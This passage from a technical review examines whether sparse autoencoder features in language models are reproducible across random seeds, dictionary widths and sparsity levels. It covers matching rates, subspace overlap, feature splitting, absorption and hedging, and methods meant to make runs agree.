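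How models use the circle is also uncertain. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. Engels and colleagues showed that the model's answer depends on the activation's position in the plane, but it could do so without the model calculating by moving around the circle.

### Predictions and concessions

The subspace view makes several predictions that researchers can test:

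- Latents for a multi-dimensional concept should often lack a match in another run, while latents for one-dimensional concepts should usually have one. Frequent mismatches on concepts known to have one dimension would need another explanation, such as the one Delisle and Tan found.
- The groups of latents that represent a concept in two runs should span nearly the same subspace. Overlap no better than chance would count against the view.
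- Replacing one group's contribution with the other's should leave the reconstruction and the model's output almost unchanged. Two accurate SAEs will have similar total reconstructions anyway, so the test has to compare one group at a time.
- The model should have no preferred directions within the subspace. Spokes like those for weekdays would count against this.

On this view, training creates definite structure in the model, and a concept with only one dimension can have a definite direction, as those who think features belong to the model hold. But the discovery method's seed and objective can determine an individual latent, which is what those who think features are artifacts argue. A description of the latent at 60 degrees may be accurate even though another run might have no latent there.

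### When overlap is trivial

One objection is that large subspaces overlap regardless of what they represent. If two groups of latents each span the entire activation space, their subspaces are identical. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* makes the same point about neural recordings, where a standard alignment score is always 1 if the subspace has as many dimensions as there are neurons.

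Researchers usually compare subspaces by their principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. Averaging the squared cosines gives a score from 0 to 1. For random subspaces of p and q dimensions in a space of d dimensions, the expected score is

max(p, q) / d

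Two random planes in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have an overlap score of about 0.003, but two random 460-dimensional subspaces would score 0.60. The unstable latents in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* effectively span about 59–65% of GPT-2's dimensions, so subspaces of that size would overlap substantially by chance. High overlap between small subspaces is much less likely by chance. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of 88.7 degrees, almost perpendicular, between random low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions.

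The minimum control is therefore a comparison with random subspaces of the same size. A stricter control accounts for activations varying far more in some directions than in others. The neuroscience paper *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* used 10,000 random subspaces biased toward the directions in which the recorded activity varied most.

Subspace comparisons in language models need this correction too, at least when the score gives more weight to directions with more variance. In the GPT-2 layer that Delisle and Tan studied, any two subspaces that both contained the dominant direction would score at least 0.97 on such a measure, even if they had nothing else in common.

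In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested small groups of latents in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They chose five latents that lacked close counterparts in other runs but had meanings they could check against known protein sites. Four responded to zinc-binding sites and one to part of an enzyme's active site. For each latent, they collected up to eight latents per run with the most similar activity and compared the subspaces these groups spanned. A random eight-dimensional subspace would score about 0.02 in this comparison.

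The five groups averaged 0.13, above that level but well below the 0.36 for latents that detect particular amino acids. They scored no higher than latents that had failed an interpretability test. If different runs had only chosen different directions within the same subspaces, the scores should have been much higher, since the measure gave 1.00 for a plane with rotated axes.

The choice of groups may have lowered the scores. Jedryszek and Crook selected latents by the correlation of their activity, a method that Bhalla and colleagues found unreliable for identifying latents that represent the same shape. Latents that tile a curve can be active on different inputs, so they can belong together without their activity being correlated. Jedryszek and Crook also did not vary the group size or the required correlation. Five latents from one layer are too few to reject the view in general.

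## Do the same features return when only the random seed changes?

The most direct way to check a latent is to retrain the SAE with a new seed and see whether the latent reappears. In most such experiments, the seed changes only the SAE's random starting weights, and every run uses the same data in the same order. The shared order probably makes latents easier to match, as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges, so fully independent runs might produce fewer matching latents than these experiments suggest.

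### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the neurons in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw 8 billion tokens. Their strict rule counts a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same latent in the other SAE. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. An earlier version on EleutherAI's blog gives 53% for what looks like the same pair of Pythia SAEs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

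The missing latents might still turn up in other runs, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. They found that 58% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in one other SAE, and about 35% had none in any of the other eight. The share without a counterpart fell more slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are not many to extrapolate from, but if the curve does level off, every new SAE will contain some latents that no other run has found.

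Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored the descriptions. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss patterns that a researcher would want to know about. But being readable doesn't show that the Supreme Court latent belongs to the model, since SAEs trained on random networks also produce readable latents.

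Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionary wider or allowed more active latents, and rose with longer training. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also found less overlap at greater width, but its counts suggest a different reading:

| Width | Active latents (k) | Share with a match in the other run | Number with a match |
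|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 3,564 |
| 32,768 | 64 | 55% | 17,856 |

As the SAEs get wider, the number of matched latents grows 38-fold, but the number of unmatched latents grows even faster, so the matched share falls. The atomic theory predicts this if the extra latents represent rarer features.

### Why another experiment found 80% agreement

Song and colleagues argue that much higher consistency is possible. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. For each type they tried several settings and kept the one whose runs agreed most. TopK and BatchTopK did best, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80.

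This figure is an average cosine, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is a count of latents above a threshold. An average near 0.8 is compatible with many missing latents. For example, if 60% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest have 0.55, the average is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79

In the *Neighbor Crowding* experiments, the best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.79, and 64% of latents had a match above 0.7 in both of the other runs.

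The two groups' SAEs probably differed in more than how they were scored. For one pair of TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues report that 83% of matched latents had a cosine similarity above 0.58, and their figures imply an average of 0.83. Given these numbers, at least about 58% of the pairs must have been above 0.7. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, which should raise agreement, and chose their settings for high agreement.

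They also compared only decoder vectors, and adding the encoder can change the result a lot. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but fewer than 2% passed a rule like Paulo and Belrose's, which also compares encoder vectors.

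A high cosine did correspond to a similar meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then rate how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while those around 0.1 averaged 1.7.

Agreement also rose with frequency. The rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51, while the most common averaged 0.96. Song and colleagues found the same trend in artificial data with 400,000 features of very unequal frequency and an SAE with only 1,000 latents. This fits the recovery principle, which guarantees recovery only for common atoms. But frequency is far from a complete explanation, because many of the unshared latents in Paulo and Belrose's study were active more often than latents that all nine runs shared.

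We cannot infer the share of true features recovered from a PW-MCC of 0.80. In Song and colleagues' artificial test with spare latents, the SAE recovered the true features well (0.95) even though the runs agreed less (0.77). When they gave the SAE 80 latents for 800 features, both scores were low, at 0.75 and 0.60. Runs can therefore disagree because the SAE has spare latents or because it has too few, and nobody knows which applies to a real model.

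### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues looked at individual latents instead of averages. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match.

The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but individual latents varied widely. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose's 35% is hard to compare with this 10% because they used a strict rule and a wider dictionary. But if each run divided up activation space arbitrarily, it would be hard to explain why half of the latents return almost every time.

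Stable and unstable latents responded to different kinds of text. Typical descriptions of unstable latents were "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and "words starting with 'Div'". Stable ones responded, for example, to reflexive pronouns or to "no longer" and similar expressions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

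Stable latents also mattered more to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the stable latents still lowered explained variance much more. It also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions more when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reduced reconstructions. This is evidence that stable latents as a group capture more of what the model uses, but it does not test what each latent does.

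The most informative result comes from a control in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group collapsed and most latents were unstable, but many still had accurate descriptions, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. So reproducibility distinguishes a trained model from a random one where readability does not. The collapse is also evidence against the idea that runs agree only because any network passes on patterns in the text. Random activations may simply be harder for an SAE to fit, but if text alone were enough to make latents stable, many should have been stable in the random model too.

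When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then leveled off at about 8%. The share also varied with the layer, the model, and the width of the dictionary. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, quadrupling the dictionary's width raised it from 6% to 47%.

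The type of SAE mattered as well:

| SAE type on GPT-2 | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 3.8% | 60% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents and the worst reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their L1 SAEs had many rarely active latents that hardly matched between runs, which lowered the average agreement. Brzozowski and Chung mention a similar suggestion that the conflict is partly due to different numbers of dead latents.

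Dorrell showed that the L1 penalty can favor latents that merge a parent feature with its child, so even if L1 produces more stable latents, they may not be truer.

### Do the unstable latents share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different choices of direction within the same region of activation space. They first measured how many dimensions each group of latents occupies, using the effective rank:

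ER = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ's are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the group's decoder vectors. They measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. If the vectors extend equally along r axes and not at all along the others, the effective rank is r. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was roughly 450–500 for unstable latents (59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions) and roughly 620 for stable ones (about 80%).

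They then tested whether this region is the same in different runs. Let X hold the unstable decoder vectors of one run, and let P project onto the r most important axes of the unstable vectors from another run. The share of X that these axes capture is

‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

This share was nearly as high as when the axes came from the same run. A simple classifier that learned to recognize unstable decoder vectors in one run worked almost as well in another. The unstable latents of different runs therefore occupy much the same part of activation space.

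That is weaker evidence than the subspace view needs, because subspaces this large overlap substantially even by chance. Small groups of latents provide a stricter test, and those that Jedryszek and Crook compared in the protein model Boltz-1 overlapped little. Gerasimov and colleagues say that shared subspaces can produce instability, but they don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

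To show that the mechanism can work, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, combining eight at a time. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. One would expect this from the uniqueness theorem, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent and so violate the spark condition.

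The low figure is still a little surprising. If each run had spread 20 latents around the plane, almost every latent would have had a neighbor within 46 degrees in the other runs, close enough to count as a match. So many of the latents assigned to these features must have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together within it.

A follow-up test bears on what instability means. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which exactly one unstable latent was active, and computed

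h − ĥ + ĝ

where h is the activation, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and ĝ is the unstable latent's contribution to it. If the SAE has represented the other features correctly, subtracting ĥ removes them, and adding ĝ back leaves approximately the one true feature from the plane. Clustering these vectors partly recovered the 20 true directions. The method relied on knowing that there were 20, so it is not a practical tool. But the data did contain definite directions that the SAEs had failed to find. An unstable latent in a reproducible subspace is therefore no proof that the model lacks a preferred direction there.

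Groups of related items may be more reproducible than single latents, as Barez and colleagues suggest for broad semantic clusters. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a related result for dictionaries that group related tokens using the weights a language model uses to score possible next tokens. When two runs grouped the same tokens together, a third run recovered 72–75% of them, compared with 43–49% for a simple search for the nearest tokens. The complete groups still varied between runs, and counting only tokens that two runs had already grouped together inflates the recovery rate.

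### Predicting which latents will return

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to identify them from a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs, each with 8,192 latents, at each of three sparsity levels on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using a billion tokens.

About 64% of latents were stable (matched in both other runs) with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. Much of the drop came from dead latents, since 69% of the latents with k = 256 were never active. But even among those active often enough to analyze, only about 16% were stable. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 dimensions, so k = 256 is the largest value for which the spark condition can hold. When each activation can use that many latents, sparsity does little to determine a unique dictionary.

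Lim and colleagues then measured six properties of each latent in one run, including how often it was active and how much it contributed to the reconstruction, and trained a classifier to predict stability from them. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time with k = 64. Ranking by frequency alone was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The classifier worked nearly as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M without retraining. On GPT-2 it reached 77%, but only after the researchers rescaled its inputs for that model.

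The best single predictor, at 82%, was crowding, a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room to rotate the latents.

In a crowded region, a latent might pass the threshold only because it matches a neighbor of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the latents were active. The median correlation in activity was 0.90 for matched latents, against 0.03 or less for the second-best match. The agreement was closest in the most crowded regions. Stable latents in these regions therefore seem to be the same latents in each run, not arbitrary members of a shared subspace.

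This makes Gerasimov and colleagues' subspace explanation for the latents that fail to return less natural, though it does not refute it. If latents were unstable because many of them shared a few dimensions, they should be crowded together, but the unstable latents in Lim and colleagues' SAEs were relatively isolated. Lim and colleagues suggest that isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so latents that training barely moved would look isolated and would not reappear with a different seed. Measuring how far unstable latents moved from their starting points would help to decide between these explanations.

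### Methods that make runs agree

Several researchers have tried to make SAEs more reproducible. Some methods select latents that separate runs found independently, while others train the runs to agree, so the significance of the resulting agreement depends on the method.

Ensembles combine separately trained SAEs. The simplest version, which Gerasimov and colleagues credit to Gadgil and colleagues, keeps every latent from every run, so it covers more features but doesn't separate the reproducible latents from the rest. Gerasimov and colleagues instead remove near-duplicates, rank the remaining latents by how often they reappear across runs, and build a new dictionary from the top 16,384. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. On standard evaluations, it scored slightly better on probing (0.67 against 0.66) and interpretability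 (0.85 against 0.82), and slightly worse on two others. A dictionary of the least reproducible latents did worse than an SAE trained equally briefly from random weights.

The pooled dictionary is reasonably good evidence about the model, because its latents came from independent runs. But further training shifted some of them toward directions that reappear less often, presumably because those directions improved the reconstruction. Discarding all the latents that don't reappear reliably would therefore probably make the reconstruction worse.

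Other methods change the training itself, such as Marks and colleagues' mutual feature regularization. As Jedryszek and Crook describe it, this method trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to converge on similar features, on the assumption that features that appear in several runs are more likely to be real. But because the training rewards agreement, agreement between those SAEs is not independent evidence that the features are real. Comparing them with SAEs from a separate group would be a fairer test.

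Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed a strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive with k = 40. These percentages imply that the number of shared latents rose from fewer than about 330 to about 600, a much smaller proportional increase than in the share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, though they did not train one.

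Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents had even a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable at the same layer of the same model. Lim and colleagues' SAEs were half as wide, and training length may also have mattered. Among the latents they could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Low agreement between seeds can therefore result from too little training, which has no bearing on whether the model has definite features.

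*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, uses a milder constraint, which keeps the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at exactly 1. If an activation contains only one latent's decoder direction, at strength s, the encoder computes s for that latent before any offset or competition from other latents. Brzozowski and Chung report that the constraint improved both reconstruction and agreement between seeds. The constraint does not favor any particular direction, so the extra agreement is harder to dismiss as something the constraint forces.

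The SAE that Nelson and colleagues designed for consistency, called iSAE for "identifiable SAE", combines three changes. Adding them one at a time gave these results on Pythia-160M:

| Design | Average cosine of matched directions | Active latents in common | In common with a greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 40% | 35% |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.87 | 63% | 40% |
| Penalty for overlapping directions added | 0.86 | 53% | 47% |
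| Five-step encoder added | 0.80 | 38% | 34% |

The right-hand column comes from a test of whether the encoder caused the disagreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues kept each dictionary but replaced its encoder with a greedy search, a slower algorithm that adds latents one at a time according to how well they explain what remains of the activation. On one set of artificial data, with negative strengths allowed, this raised agreement from 49% to 91%, so the encoder had caused most of the disagreement there. On Pythia, it lowered agreement for every design. One explanation is that real activations have several sparse descriptions of about equal quality, and that an ordinary encoder hides some of this ambiguity by making similar choices in each run. The penalty did raise agreement under the greedy search, as the theory predicts, but the runs still had fewer than half of their active latents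 in common.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence when a constraint produces it. In an extreme case, if two runs use the same random decoder and training never changes it, their dictionaries agree perfectly, but only because they share the decoder. Real constraints are less crude, and one that matches how the model works could help every run find the right features. To support that claim, the constrained latents would have to reconstruct the activations about as well as unconstrained ones do and match the latents that unconstrained runs find repeatedly. They should also be much less stable across seeds when the model's weights are random.

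### How a shared starting point imitates agreement

Archetypal SAEs, whose directions must be averages of real data, come close to the extreme case, because their runs originally all began with the same cluster centers. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. The average cosines between matched directions in two runs were:

| | Image model (DINOv2) | Language model (Pythia-160M) |
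|---|---|---|
| TopK, different random starts | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Ordinary TopK SAEs with the shared start agreed with one another more than archetypal SAEs did, so the shared start was enough to explain the stability. The archetypal constraint reduced agreement and worsened the reconstructions.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs start apart and converge. Ordinary TopK SAEs stabilize. On Pythia-160M, the average nearest-neighbor cosine between two runs rose to about 0.83 over 50 million tokens. For archetypal SAEs with different random starts, it rose from 0.12 to only 0.65. These experiments covered one layer of each model and one group of settings, but the convergence of the TopK runs is good evidence that the activations themselves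 favor certain directions.

A shared seed can have the same effect as shared cluster centers. Suppose a latent starts in the same random direction in two runs, and training turns it in perpendicular directions. If each final direction has a cosine of c with the starting direction, the two final directions have a cosine of c² with each other, which passes the 0.7 threshold when c is at least 0.84. The two latents can therefore each turn by up to 33 degrees, learn nothing in common and still count as a match.

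Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used these SAEs to match latents between neighboring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably succeeded because of the shared seed. Gemma Scope consists of JumpReLU SAEs, and in the JumpReLU SAE from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, most decoder directions hardly moved during training. If Gemma Scope's directions also stayed close to their starting points, many of them would match across layers regardless of what the layers represent.

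In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied which features change when a language model learns to process images. They deliberately started the new model's SAE from the old model's dictionary, so that each latent kept its index and they could measure how far its direction had rotated. This is a sensible way to track change, but it doesn't show that an SAE trained from an independent starting point would also find the latents that barely changed.

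## Do features survive a change of dictionary size or sparsity?

Researchers who train an SAE must choose its width and how many latents can be active at once, and they have no agreed way to find the right values. If the latents depend heavily on these choices, a latent could appear in every run with the same settings and still be a poor guide to the model.

### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a broad latent is replaced by narrower ones as the dictionary gets wider, as in the base64 example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. In one of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, two latents divided up the letter L. One was active on tokens that start with "l" and the other on tokens that start with "L". They trained a probe to recognize a letter from the single best latent, then added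 a second latent and counted a split if the probe's F1 score rose by more than 0.03. (F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both misses and false alarms.) *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds hierarchies into the SAE, uses the same threshold.

This kind of splitting does little harm, because the two latents together still cover the letter. Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell. Instead, latent 1085 activated, which responds to variants of the word "short". Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on the S words it did detect, so it supplied a similar amount of the S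 direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero to see which ones affected the answer. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the S direction from latent 1085, setting the rest of it to zero had no significant effect. So the model represents and uses the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary's S latent misses it.

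The gap arises because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". The activation on "short" contains s + w, which takes two active latents if each direction has its own latent. An SAE can use only one by giving the "short" latent the combined direction s + w and turning the S latent off for that word. In artificial data with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, and tuning these settings reduced but did not eliminate it.

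Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it can lower its error by mixing some of the missing feature into that latent. To observe this in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin et al. added one latent to a trained SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. An existing latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link style sheets, lost more of the new latent's direction than any other existing latent. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Making a dictionary narrower to avoid absorption therefore causes more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner dictionaries are narrow.

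### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some SAE width gives the right list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also studied two Gemma Scope SAEs.

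To test completeness, Leask and colleagues stitched SAEs together. They added the contribution of one latent from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller SAE and measured the error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined SAE was counting it twice. Comparing decoder directions predicted the outcome fairly well. In GPT-2, latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they called these latents novel. They called the rest reconstruction latents and swapped them in for the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

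Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, which had 768. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity with it of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The difference in error between the two SAEs is 18%, so information missing from the smaller one accounts for about half of it. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, not just a coarser version of the larger one.

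To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their wide dictionaries. It represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check that these breakdowns make sense, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

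The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) of similar size. This is better evidence than the decomposition alone, since any SAE will return some sparse decomposition. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But the meta-SAE explained just 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein, in which case the Einstein latent would combine broad features with a feature of its own.

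Leask and colleagues attribute such compositions to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and each shape, can describe any colored shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can describe it with only one active. The penalty favors fewer active latents, so a wide SAE may learn "blue square" even if the model has only "blue" and "square". The atomic theory's uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because some combinations of features never occur. For example, a shape with a single color is never both blue and red.

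### Too few active latents

All eight GPT-2 SAEs had the same sparsity penalty, and at every width an average of only 35 to 44 latents were active, which may be too few. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that this average, known as L0, has a correct value, and that SAEs mix features together when L0 is wrong.

The researchers built artificial activations from five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, their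 latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" direction.

This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at a time. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss, so training will move away from it even if it starts there. Mixing affected every latent at an L0 of 5. It also occurred at an L0 of 18, but many latents remained correct.

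To find a suitable L0 for a real model, they averaged the absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions, reasoning that latents overlap more when the same features are mixed into them. In the 50-feature test, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probes also worked best at about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one, since the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

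Choosing the sparsity level by agreement between seeds would give a different result. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents became more common as k rose from 32 to 80. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a very sparse SAE can be more reproducible but describe the model less accurately.

### Widths from 512 to 131,072

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* studies TopK SAEs trained on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. As the dictionary width rose from 512 to 131,072, k, the number of latents active for each text, rose from 32 to 128. The paper calls a latent persistent if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary.

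In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. When the researchers matched latents by their activity instead of their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The shares were lower at other widths, as these results for Gemini show:

| Width | Match after a change of seed | Match after raising k to 128 | Match in every larger dictionary |
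|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

Agreement between seeds is a rough ceiling for the other two columns. At a width of 32,768, only slightly fewer latents survived a change of width or sparsity than survived a change of seed. At 512, nearly every latent survived a new seed, but only 59% survived in all the wider dictionaries. Hedging could explain this, because a dictionary that small has to merge many features, and training with different seeds may produce the same mixtures. The test was also stricter at 512, where a latent needed a match in eight larger dictionaries, compared with two at 32,768.

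As the recovery principle predicts, persistent latents tended to be common ones. At widths of 16,384 and above, a persistent latent was more frequent than a non-persistent one 80–92% of the time. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus many more rare ones. By contrast, grouping the same data into more clusters only made the clusters smaller.

The researchers also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text, some of which overlapped. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another mixture, compared with at most 15% of directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is a fairly weak baseline because components with similar variance can rotate into one another when the data change slightly.

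### The parent that came back

The atomic theory predicts that parents lost to splitting return in larger dictionaries. To test this, the researchers looked for latents that matched known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. On average, the best latents for both broad and narrow categories were in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

The clearest case of a returning parent was a latent for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words with each prefix that activated the selected "a" latent:

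| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of those words instead of the general "a" latent. At 131,072, the general "a" latent covered them again, alongside a latent for each of the four longer prefixes.

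However, k quadrupled between the last two rows. When the researchers used a k of 128 for the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too small a k. The return of the "a" latent is therefore good evidence that SAEs can lose a parent because they have too few active latents, but weak evidence that greater width alone brings parents back. The overlap between directions also fits this explanation, since the median cosine between the "a" prefix latents fell from 0.14 at a width of 32,768, where k was 64, to 0.01 at 131,072.

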